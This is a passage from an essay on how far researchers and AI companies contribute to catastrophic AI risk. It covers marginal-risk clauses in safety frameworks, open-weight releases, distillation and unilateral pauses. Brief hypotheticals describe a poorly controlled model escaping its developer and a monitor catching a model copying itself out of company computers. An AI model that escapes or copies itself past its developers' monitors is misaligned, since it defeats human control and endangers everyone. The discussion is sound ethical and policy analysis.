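Venkatesh also notes that replacement is rarely complete. Under some climate schemes, companies must hold permits for what they emit, so if one household burns less fuel, other companies can buy the spare permits and burn more. But some fuel may stay in the ground, and slowing emissions may reduce the harm even if total emissions end up the same.

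Timing could matter a lot for AI. Suppose developers take fourteen months to turn the technique into a dangerous model, so the model appears on 1 May of the following year instead of 1 August. Suppose also that each month it runs without a certain safeguard adds half a percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe.

| When the safeguard is ready | Risk if the team publishes in March | Risk if only the rival publishes, in June |
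|---|---|---|
| 1 July, whenever the model appears | 1% (two months) | None |
| 1 November, whenever the model appears | 3% (six months) | 1.5% (three months) |
| Four months after the model appears | 2% (four months) | 2% (four months) |

If the safeguard arrives on a fixed date, publishing in March makes a difference because people are exposed to the dangerous model for longer, even though it was coming anyway. If safety researchers can build the safeguard only by studying the model, both arrive three months sooner and the risk is the same size. The team's paper is still a cause of that risk, but only an account of contribution can explain why.

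A three-month lead can also persist or disappear. A commenter on the LessWrong post *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* supposes that important discoveries have to come in sequence, in which case making one a year early brings all the later ones forward too. But something other than ideas may set the pace. Dzmitry Bahdanau helped introduce attention a few years before the Transformer, and *Pandemonium*, a history of the design, quotes him calling it "a nearly obvious idea that was waiting for GPUs to be fast enough". If everyone would have had to wait for faster GPUs (the chips developers use to train neural networks) anyway, finding the idea early gains little time.

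Safety rules could have the same effect. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that each laboratory could commit not to pass certain limits until it can better understand and monitor its models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses this proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). If the laboratories kept to such limits, a technique found three months early would bring them to the next limit sooner, but they would have to wait there.

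### How often someone else is close behind

Most discoverers probably don't have a rival three months behind them. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies suggesting that another group gets there first in about 2 to 3 per cent of academic projects. If that were the chance each year that somebody else would publish an abandoned idea, the chance that nobody did so within twenty years would be 54 to 67 per cent. Ideas that look important in advance attract more people, so their yearly chance may be higher. If it were 10 per cent, the chance that nobody published within twenty years would fall to 12 per cent, but the average wait would still be about ten years.

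*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reaches a very different conclusion, that breakthroughs are inevitable when the conditions are right. Li and colleagues looked for influential papers that had replaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later researchers cited the new work and stopped citing the old. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for example, each reformulated results of Kurt Gödel's in the 1930s. They infer inevitability from their finding that breakthroughs often come in such groups. But two papers can replace the same predecessor without containing the same discovery. Their data also leave out conference papers, the form in which researchers publish most machine learning work.

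Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied 36,113 papers submitted to one of machine learning's main conferences between 2017 and 2025. Huang searched for pairs of papers from the same year, by different people, that led to similar later work. Only 162 pairs passed the initial filters, and four of those were on the same topic. Simultaneous discovery seems to be much rarer in AI than in physics.

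AI researchers may still be easy to replace. Huang suggests that posting papers online before formal publication may turn parallel discoveries into a sequence. A group that sees its idea in somebody else's preprint cites the preprint and builds on it, so there may be no second paper to count.

The behaviour of AI companies is also evidence, but it is mixed. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models, from several companies, were only a few months of progress apart. This suggests that companies can quickly match one another, but some may have been copying ideas they would not have found alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR, an outside evaluator, had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate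 other AI developers". It would have little reason to hide ideas that its rivals were about to find themselves.

AI may be making researchers easier to replace. Scientific American describes AI-assisted proofs that appeared at almost the same time, about unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to prevent an encrypted message from being copied. When separate researchers give the same model the same question, they may get answers at almost the same time. If this becomes common in machine learning, it will more often be true that someone else would have found a given result, but that will not show that the person who did find it contributed nothing.

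### Later researchers, funders and deployers

Many people made choices of their own between the 2017 paper and any dangerous model. Other researchers improved the design, investors paid for the chips, and companies decided what to train and who could use it. Hart and Honoré would not have applied their test through choices like these, but Wright would. On Wright's view, the paper is a cause of the risk, and so are the investment and the decision to deploy. The causal chain also runs back to Bahdanau and to the engineers who designed the chips. An assassin's great-grandmother is likewise part of the causal chain leading to the killing, so being part of such a chain is little evidence of responsibility.

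Venkatesh discusses a similar chain that the philosopher Iris Marion Young described in the clothing industry. Small manufacturers overwork and underpay their staff. They depend on exporters, who depend on multinational companies, and everyone is under pressure to keep costs down. A manufacturer that treated its workers better would lose its orders to a harsher rival, and a multinational that paid more would lose business too. If being replaceable meant not contributing, nobody in this chain would have contributed to the workers' suffering. An AI researcher, the company that uses her technique and the investor who pays for the training may all be replaceable in the same way, and it would be just as strange to conclude that none of them contributed to the risk.

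Later choices can affect how much a technique achieves. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computing, so a large part of its effect depended on people deciding to spend more on computing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some techniques help a great deal in large training runs but bring little benefit in small ones, or even make the results worse. The original paper is still one of the causes, because the extra spending would have achieved much less without it. But a researcher may therefore have no good way of telling, when she publishes, what her technique will make possible.

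People who only build on other people's models may also worry about contributing to the risk. In 2023, the software designer Andy Matuschak was excited by the new language models and had many ideas for using them. In *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?* (Matuschak 2023), he asked whether designing such systems, or even discussing them in public, would make the problem worse. "Worse enough that I have a moral obligation to desist?" he wrote. He had not made up his mind.

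His question assumes that what matters is how much worse he would make things. The NESS test could count him as a contributor even if he made them no worse, for instance if his work was one of many demonstrations that together persuaded investors to pay for a dangerous model. But that would not settle whether he should stop. In *The future of AI in our hands?*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) distinguish responsibility for guiding AI in future from blame for what has already happened, and hold that people can have responsibility for guiding AI only if they have a corresponding influence. By that standard, a researcher whom others could easily replace might have little responsibility for where AI goes next, even though her last paper is among the causes of the danger.

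### Techniques that later methods replaced

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published rules for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. Two years later, another group showed that these rules put too much of the budget into model size and too little into text. The group's corrected rules are called Chinchilla scaling, after its model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 levels of computing.

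The 2020 rules contributed to the models that developers built with them, even though better rules would have made those models more capable. It is less clear whether the rules contribute to the risk from a model trained today. They are no longer part of the method, so any contribution has to come through their influence on what replaced them. A flawed technique can prompt people to replace it without giving them anything they use in the replacement. Even if the 2020 rules led researchers to look for better ones, and so to Chinchilla scaling and more capable models, that would not be enough to show that they contributed. By the same reasoning, the boulder would be a cause of the hiker's survival because it made her duck.

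There is a stronger case for counting the LSTM as a contributing part. "Attention Is All You Need" describes the Transformer as "dispensing with recurrence and convolutions entirely", so no part of an LSTM survives in it. But researchers first developed attention as an addition to recurrent networks, and the Transformer kept attention and dropped the recurrence. Recurrent networks therefore plausibly helped to produce the design that replaced them. By contrast, if developers abandoned a technique before anyone built a dangerous model, and its successors took nothing from it, then the technique is like Paula's poison, in that it might have led to harm but something else did so first.

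The Transformer may be replaced too. NVIDIA reports that Aidan Gomez, one of the Transformer's inventors, told an audience that the world needs something better and that he hopes another design will succeed it. If researchers use Transformer models to find that design, the 2017 paper will be among the causes of whatever risk the new models bring, even if those models contain nothing the paper described.

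## Whether releasing one model is a blameworthy contribution

A company that releases a finished model is closer to any resulting harm than the researchers whose techniques it used, but it can offer the same excuse, that its contribution made no difference. Suppose three companies already offer models that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, and a determined user can get round the safeguards on all three. A fourth company then releases a comparable model with similar safeguards. Anyone who wants this kind of help knows about the first three and can use any of them as easily as the fourth. The chance of an attack is 1 per cent a year with or without the new release.

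If only making a difference matters, the danger of an attack gives the fourth company no reason to hold its model back. Under the NESS test, however, the release is a cause of the risk, because the fourth model and the people who would misuse it are together enough to create the 1 per cent risk, and those people would not be enough without a model. The danger continues from year to year, and the fourth model helps to sustain it from the day it appears. The release therefore does not come too late to be a cause, unlike the fire that arrived after the house had burned down.

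If an attack happens, the verdict depends on which model the attacker used. If he used one of the first three, the fourth had no part in the attack, just as Billy's rock had no part in breaking the bottle. If he used the fourth, its release was one of the causes, even though another model would have served him equally well.

On Wieland and van Oeveren's participation view, the verdict on a release depends on whether it adds to an underlying dimension that causes harm. Releasing one model adds to the number of dangerous models on offer but not to what an attacker can do, so these two possible dimensions lead to opposite verdicts. Kutz's version of the view doesn't apply, because rival companies have no shared project.

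On both the helping and security accounts, whether the fourth release contributes to the harm depends on whether the first three companies can still withdraw their models. If they can, an attack might fail to happen because too few companies kept a dangerous model available, so the fourth release could help to bring one about. The release also makes the danger more secure, since four companies instead of three would have to withdraw their models to remove it. But if copies of the first three models are already on thousands of private computers, an attack can't be prevented by a lack of available models. The fourth release is then superfluous in Nefsky's sense and doesn't make the danger more secure.

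| Account | Verdict on the fourth release | Fact that could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-making | Nothing counts against it | Whether the risk really stays at 1 per cent |
| NESS test | A cause of the risk | For an actual attack, which model the attacker used |
| Participation | Takes part in the harm on one choice of underlying dimension but not on the other | Whether the underlying dimension is the number of dangerous models or what attackers can do |
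| Helping | Could help to bring about an attack | Whether the other companies can still withdraw their models |
| Security | Makes the danger more secure | Whether the other companies can still withdraw their models |

### The risk that one more model adds

AI companies often judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research centre GovAI, consider this sensible in general. Catastrophes are rare and hard to predict, so it is easier to compare a model with a baseline than to estimate its total risk. The baseline might be what people can do without AI, the models available in some past year, the company's own previous model or, controversially, a competitor's model.

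There is a good case even for that choice. Suppose blocking biological questions would occupy all the fourth company's safety engineers for six months, and attackers would turn to the other three models. Those engineers could instead fix a fault that makes the model give users dangerous medical advice. Like Parfit's rescuer, who should save K's arm because somebody else will save J's life, they should work where they can make a difference. If the company holds its model back, it may also lose customers to less careful rivals, along with the revenue that funds its safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

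But this case assumes that the total risk stays the same, which Williams and colleagues think is often false. An attacker may not know that a rival's model would help him, or may find it harder to use. He may also achieve more with two models than with either alone, if they have different strengths. When the harm comes from accidents, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicide, each additional user is another person at risk. And if one poorly controlled model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping its developer, a second could roughly double the chance of an escape.

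A company may also be wrong about its rivals, since it can't see all their safeguards and may take their claims about what their models can do at face value. Even its own model can be hard to assess. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while still unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company that says its release will change nothing is therefore often guessing, and even a small chance of being wrong can matter when the possible harm is catastrophic.

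### What the companies' policies allow

Several companies have nevertheless written comparisons with rivals into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it.

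Anthropic's policy has changed more. Williams and colleagues quote its May 2025 version, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If Anthropic did so, it also had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The current version, in force since 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, but it has made commitments meant to keep it in line with them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

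In 2025 Anthropic could relax a promised safeguard because a rival was careless, whereas now it promises some safeguards only if its rivals are careful too. A revision in February 2026 had already dropped an earlier pledge, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse the change.

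Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, went furthest. According to Williams and colleagues, it treated a model as reaching the critical threshold only if a particular disaster would not occur without that model. This is the but-for test, and it has the usual fault that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither model is critical. Meta has since produced a new document, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework made a narrower allowance, under which the company might adjust its security for a model that can do nothing meaningfully different from public models with weaker security.

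### Careless neighbours and small steps

Some critics reject marginal-risk reasoning altogether, pointing out that nobody would accept it from a biology laboratory. A director whose laboratory has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic plainly isn't excused by learning that another laboratory is just as careless. Williams and colleagues similarly doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had caused more deaths.

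But someone who reasons about marginal risk can condemn both. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the combined risk is 1.99 per cent a month, so each adds almost its full 1 per cent. A plane crash also adds to the number of deaths, whatever happens to other companies' planes. By contrast, releasing the last of the four models adds no risk.

A related complaint is that "everyone else is doing it" is no excuse for endangering people's lives. The company can reply that its excuse is the lack of any effect, not other people's bad behaviour. The strength of this reply seems to depend on what the company gains. In Barry's example, Susan may tip her waste into the poisoned river to save two strangers, but not to spare herself a trip to the dump. Similarly, the reply seems stronger when a company moves its engineers to work that will protect somebody than when it removes a safeguard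 to save money.

Critics also argue that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk must be about a third to a tenth of the total. Even a tenth of a serious risk of human extinction would be far too much. The arithmetic is roughly right when the risks are small and independent, but less accurate when they are large. Suppose three developers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 87.5 per cent, and without one of them it would be 75 per cent, so the third developer adds 12.5 percentage points, or a seventh of the total. It adds even less if all three use similar methods and would fail together. But 12.5 percentage points is still a large added risk, and a third developer may also make the other two hurry.

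A limit on marginal risk is harder to defend when risk rises in small steps. Suppose a company refuses to release any model that adds more than one percentage point to the existing risk. It has a model that would add three, so it releases three successive versions that add one point each, and all of them pass. If ten companies each add a point in the same month, the risk rises by ten points even though every company has obeyed the limit. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. It resembles the thousand turns of the torturer's switch, except that here each step does make things worse.

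The natural remedy is a fixed baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how the company meets its legal obligations, compares how much a model would help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon with how much the tools available in 2021 would. Anthropic's policy similarly uses as its baseline what a team could do towards a new kind of biological or chemical weapon with only the best AI models of 2023. Against a fixed baseline, three small increases count as one large one. The drawback is that a company may have to pay for safeguards that protect nobody, because its rivals' models have already made the same help available.

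Finally, the critics say that developers should agree not to build dangerous systems, and that marginal-risk reasoning makes agreement less likely. If every company compares itself with the least careful one, a single defector can lower everybody's standards. OpenAI's requirement to be more careful than the other developer limits the damage, but if every company had this rule, they could all end up only slightly more careful than the worst. Anthropic's conditional commitments are a better reply, since they resemble Regan's idea that people should be ready to cooperate with anyone willing. But if each company waits until it is confident that the others will cooperate, nobody may go first. Anthropic's policy suggests that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

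### Releases that nobody can reverse

Whether a company can withdraw a model depends mainly on how the model was released. A model's weights are the numbers it learned during training, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. A company that hosts a model keeps the weights and lets people send requests to the model, so the company can watch for misuse, close accounts, strengthen safeguards or switch the model off. An open-weight release lets anyone download the weights. The company can't get them back, and users can train the model further to remove its safeguards.

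Suppose the first three companies host their models and the fourth publishes its weights. The chance of an attack this year may still be 1 per cent, but the release now makes a difference, because the danger from the fourth model will continue even if the other three companies end the danger from theirs by fixing their safeguards after two years. After the release, the companies can no longer remove the danger by acting together. The fourth company therefore can't excuse itself by saying that its model is no more capable than the others.

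Once one company has published a dangerous model's weights, releasing a similar model matters less. Guarding weights from thieves does little good if anyone can download an equally capable model, and Williams and colleagues think the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows companies to take this into account. But a hosted model can still add risk, because running an open-weight model may take powerful computers and some skill, so a would-be attacker may find a hosted one much easier to use.

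### Learning from a closed model's answers

Hosting a model doesn't stop a rival from copying some of what it can do. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accuses six Chinese companies of doing this. It describes millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024, in violation of the American companies' terms of use. It says, for instance, that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3.

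The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use the technique. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (Reuters, 2026), which also draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reports an American official's statement that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

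In one distillation project that Reuters describes, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then used these examples to further train an Alibaba model. Distillation can transfer particular skills, but it can't reproduce everything the stronger model can do, and developers still need a lot of computing power.

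The disagreement is mostly about how large the contribution was. Even if distillation was only one factor, a closed model contributed to its rival's abilities if the rival trained on its answers and would have been less capable without distillation. This can be true even if no single American model was necessary. The agencies list eighteen models that Moonshot used, including one with open weights, so it might have done as well without any one of them. In that case the American models' contributions would be overdetermined, like those of the seven factories.

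Distillation also complicates the appeal to marginal risk. Suppose a company hosts a model, a rival trains its own model on the answers and publishes that model, and the company then cites the rival's model as a reason to weaken the safeguards on its next one. The company's next release may add little risk, because the rival's model is already available. But the company helped to create the baseline it is using to measure that risk. It also can't undo the damage by switching off its first model, because the rival's model will still be available.

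This does not make the American company responsible for everything its rivals do, since they chose to train on its answers, often by evading its controls. But it is now much harder for a developer to claim it could not have foreseen such training. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) had reported in August that military researchers were training their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The three agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns of use, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers and share information with each other. A company that releases a model without trying any of these precautions is easier to blame than one whose precautions fail.

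### What the developer knew and could have done

Under Braham and van Hees's conditions, the fourth company is responsible for the risk only if it had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing. Whether it deserves blame also depends on what its managers knew and cared about.

Developers often know much about the danger before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that its Astra model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A company that has made such a finding can't claim it didn't know of the danger, although it may be blameless if its safeguards are good enough. Avoiding testing would not excuse a company either, just as a doctor who should have read about a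 drug's side effects is at fault for not knowing them. Williams and colleagues add that a company may be particularly exposed to legal claims if it recognises a risk, adds protections and later weakens them because a rival weakened its own.

Besides publishing the weights or abandoning the model, the developer could also host it, limit it to vetted users or wait until its safeguards improve. Waiting is realistic even for a leading company. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A smaller company that would go bankrupt if it waited has a better excuse, but bankruptcy excuses much less than the carjacker's gun or a herder's starving family does.

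Marginal-risk reasoning can work against a company that accepts that it contributes to a risk but argues that the benefits justify the release. If the fourth model adds little danger because three others can do the same things, it probably also adds little benefit, because doctors and students can already use those three. If the fourth is cheaper or better at some tasks, the company has to check whether it is also cheaper or better for an attacker.

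The company can still appeal to the good it does by being in the market. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic, which he runs, by arguing that a careful company can make the whole industry safer than it would be without that company. Other developers can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and they have to match its good practices to attract staff. He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that a company in the lead has more of this influence but also speeds up the field.

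If Amodei is right about the influence, it could justify releases the company needs to stay competitive. It wouldn't justify every release, or removing a safeguard that the company could keep and still compete. The argument is also convenient for a company that profits from releasing models, so it would be more convincing with independent evidence that the company's influence had made its rivals safer.

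Suppose two companies release equally capable models alongside the original three, and both are causes of the same 1 per cent risk. One tested its model thoroughly, had good evidence that the release would help make its rivals safer, and now hosts the model and monitors how people use it. The other skipped the tests to launch before a trade fair. The second company's managers are blameworthy for contributing to the risk, and the first company's may not be.

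## Helping to prevent a catastrophe without making a difference

If an act can contribute to a harm without making a difference to it, an act can presumably also help to prevent a harm without making a difference. For example, if two engineers both press buttons to shut down a reactor when one button would have been enough, each helps to prevent the accident. Similarly, a safety result, a refusal to do certain work and a pause by one company might each help to prevent an AI catastrophe that would have been avoided anyway.

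In a simplified version of the case of the five AI developers, a catastrophe is certain if at least three run their systems and impossible if fewer do. Suppose four shut down, and the catastrophe doesn't happen. None of the four made a difference, because if one had carried on, only two systems would have been running. But any three shutdowns were enough to prevent the catastrophe, and two were not, since the other three developers could have gone ahead. So under the NESS test, each of the four shutdowns was a cause of the catastrophe not happening. Now suppose instead that only one developer shuts down, and the catastrophe happens.

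| Account | Four shut down, no catastrophe | One shuts down, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-making | No single shutdown mattered | The shutdown did not matter |
| NESS test | Each shutdown was a cause of the escape | The shutdown prevented nothing, but its developer was not a cause of the catastrophe |
| Helping | Each shutdown helped, if the outcome was still open | The shutdown could have helped, if the outcome was still open, but did not |
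| Security | Each shutdown made the escape more secure | The shutdown made the catastrophe less secure |

On the NESS test, the lone developer did not help to prevent the catastrophe, because it was not prevented. On Gunnemyr and Touborg's account, the developer still had a reason to shut down, because doing so reduced the number of further shutdowns needed from three to two. The boat owners had the same kind of reason to use safe paint. Nefsky can say that the developer made progress towards safety, but only if the others might still have shut down. If they were certain to carry on, the developer's shutdown was superfluous in her sense.

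Contributing to a harm and helping to prevent one are more alike in how they involve causation than in the reasons they give people to act. Chappell's voter had almost no reason to become the fifty-first person to save the world, whereas Susan seemed to have a reason not to add her waste to a river that was going to poison Sally anyway. A sixth team has little reason to repeat a safety fix that five others have already made, but a sixth company may well have a reason not to release a dangerous model that five others already offer. If a developer's rivals will certainly carry on, it might therefore do better to defend its shutdown as a way to stop contributing to the danger than as a contribution to safety.

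### The engineer who refuses

A safety result is usually easier to place in a sufficient set than a refusal is. Suppose a team builds a monitor that detects a model copying itself out of a company's computers, and an engineer sees the alarm and cuts the connection. The monitor and the engineer's response together were enough to stop the escape, and the engineer would not have responded without the monitor. If a second monitor would have caught the model a minute later, this is an ordinary case of pre-emption, and the first monitor is still a cause of the prevention.

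Suppose instead that an engineer refuses to write the code that would let a model copy itself, and nobody ever writes it. Her refusal was not enough to prevent the code from existing, because other people could have written it. To get a sufficient set of conditions, we have to add that none of them did, including thousands who had never heard of the project. Their inaction was then as necessary as hers, much as Bill Gates's absence was as necessary to the train collision as the switchman's failure to pull the switch. If the company instead hires somebody else to write the code, her refusal prevented nothing.

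Refusals also raise a problem for Touborg's theory of causation, which requires a genuine process between a cause and its effect. An alarm and a person who responds to it connect the monitor to the failed escape, but it is hard to say what connects a refusal to the absence of some code. Gunnemyr and Touborg's account of reasons needs no such process and treats acts and omissions alike. Nye and colleagues also count omissions as contributions, and treat the harm an act would have done as a benefit of not doing it. So the engineer may have had a good reason to refuse even if it is doubtful that her refusal caused anything.

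The effects of a public refusal are easier to trace. If someone who refuses to work on a project explains why in a letter, three colleagues read it and resign, and the project collapses, a series of events connects the letter to the collapse. But writing the letter is a positive act, unlike the refusal itself.

### One developer stops

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a developer can hold back without an agreement. It can "burn a lead", using the time it has gained on its rivals to work on safety, or it can drop out of the race and fall behind. A lead may not give it much time. Dropping out removes one source of danger, but the developers who remain still pose the same kind of risk.

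Dropping out could even increase the total risk. Carlsmith imagines two countries that might rush to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if the first country builds it, 60 per cent if its rival gets there first, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. By holding back, the first country raises the risk by ten percentage points if its rival rushes, but lowers it by forty if its rival also holds back.

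If the first country would win when both rushed, rushing carries a fixed 50 per cent risk of extinction, while holding back carries a risk of 10 per cent if its rival also holds back and 60 per cent if its rival rushes. If extinction is all that matters, it should hold back as long as there is more than a one in five chance that its rival will too. The threshold is higher if it also cares about who ends up in charge. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter does best to go after the stag only if the others do too. He warns that anyone who assumes that a rival will rush may help to make it true. However, some rivals may not believe in the danger, and they would rush whatever anyone else did.

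So a lot depends on whether one company's pause would influence the others. The newspaper Dawn quotes a statement by Anthropic that a pause by one laboratory "is achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less" than an agreement among several, because it would change only who was in front. A commenter on *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* calls such a pause an irreversible move, possible only once, with very little chance of leading to a global one. Another argues that if Anthropic could make advanced AI safe just by having a clever enough AI work on the problem, whichever company overtook it could presumably do the same. This is a good reply to a company that says it must stay in the race because its rivals would build the dangerous models anyway. Those rivals might also find the safety methods without its help.

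There is some reason to think companies influence one another. GovAI worries that others will use Anthropic's revised safety policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, although it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that companies won't keep. If a weaker policy can spread this way, perhaps a pause can too, but companies would have to give up far more to copy a pause.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025, says he doesn't think the company should shut down on its own now, though a time may come when it should. A reader of the LessWrong copy of that post asked what conditions would justify dropping out, and quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. Karnofsky said that if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop: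 "I don't want to be a part of this." If it was unclear what the AI wanted, he would ask what a pause could accomplish, and whether people would respond with serious regulation or with ridicule. He seems to want to avoid contributing when the danger is clear, whatever his rivals do, but when the AI's aims are unclear he wants to know whether stopping would make a difference.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

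Many people contribute to both danger and safety. Suppose a safety researcher makes a model less likely to deceive its users. The model causes less harm, but it also sells better, and the company spends the money on training a more powerful one. Under the NESS test, her work can be a necessary element of one set of conditions that prevents a disaster and of another that produces one.

One example is Carlsmith, who is unusually frank about his decision to work at Anthropic. He went there to help design the character of its model, Claude, and to work on the document that describes how Claude should behave. Yet he thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that AI will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks that Anthropic could play an important part in such a disaster, that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be able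 to impose this risk on everyone. In his view, the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the danger. He says the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that somebody else will build it anyway.

He joined because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. AI companies can do some useful things more easily than outsiders can, such as studying the most advanced models, publishing evidence of alarming behaviour and supporting regulation with the credibility of an industry leader. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that the good they do currently outweighs its marginal role in speeding up the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that this comparison could mislead, because it also depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

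Carlsmith doesn't think his decision depends entirely on whether Anthropic does more good than harm. A new employee should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever the company is already doing, but he thinks the effect of his own work matters more. He also raises a serious doubt about that work, since most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't help much with those. He answers that obeying badly written instructions could also be catastrophic, and that what the instructions say may affect how well developers can train a model to follow them.

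One reader thought that the post was a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith could instead oppose the company, for example by working towards an international treaty to restrain it and its rivals. Another answered that Carlsmith judges the strength of the arguments differently. Carlsmith had argued against the view that people should work only on restraint, on the grounds that a pause is partly meant to buy time for safety research, and that much of the good an AI company can do, such as sharing evidence of danger, makes restraint more likely. This is a fair defence of working on safety in general, but it doesn't show that he personally would do more good at Anthropic than as a campaigner for a treaty.

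A commenter on LessWrong objected to Carlsmith accepting shares in Anthropic, since he could lose a great deal of money if his own work suggested that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but planned to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family, and to reconsider later. Another Anthropic employee who holds shares had not noticed them affecting decisions at work. Somebody replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted that this was a risk, but thought that colleagues and a high-status job were much stronger sources of bias. Carlsmith's argument depends on weighing large and uncertain effects against each other, and a person with money at stake may easily misjudge them, though this doesn't show that he is wrong about Anthropic.

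### Adding one bullet and removing two

When Carlsmith says that Anthropic's good outweighs its harm, he is offsetting one against the other. This makes sense if the good and the harm are changes in the same risk to the same people. Suppose a six-chamber revolver holds three bullets, and a man is about to spin the cylinder and fire at somebody. Tom takes out two bullets and puts in one of his own. The chance of a shot falls from one in two to one in three, so Tom's involvement leaves the target better off.

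The target could still ask why Tom put a bullet in at all. If he had only taken two out, the chance would have been one in six. Tom has a good answer if the gunman would not otherwise have let him touch the gun, but not if he added the bullet because somebody paid him to. Offsetting therefore seems to justify a harmful contribution only when the good could not be done without it. Anthropic suggests that its own case is like this, because responsible developers who paused would lose their ability to do safety research. Carlsmith's account of dropping out partly conflicts with this. He thinks a company that dropped out could probably spend more of its resources on safety, though it would no longer be working at the frontier.

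Offsetting is harder to justify when different people bear the harm and receive the benefit. If Susan's waste is needed to kill Sally, Susan may not tip it in, even to save two strangers. This problem mostly doesn't arise when a catastrophe threatens everyone, but an AI company may also harm particular people, such as the victims of a cyberattack, who gain little from a lower risk of extinction.

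Contributions don't cancel out. If the revolver fires and the bullet is Tom's, he is a cause of the death, however many other bullets he removed. Nor can we subtract his degree of responsibility for preventing a shot from his degree of responsibility for causing one, because those degrees measure how close each act came to being decisive, not how much good or harm it did. We can, however, weigh the expected good of his acts against the expected harm. On that basis, Tom may have been right to touch the gun, and he may not deserve blame for the death.

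### Choosing where to help

Someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe usually has to choose between several ways of helping. Nye and colleagues argue that any account of collective action must therefore make reasons proportional to expected benefits, other things being equal. They call this the proportionality requirement.

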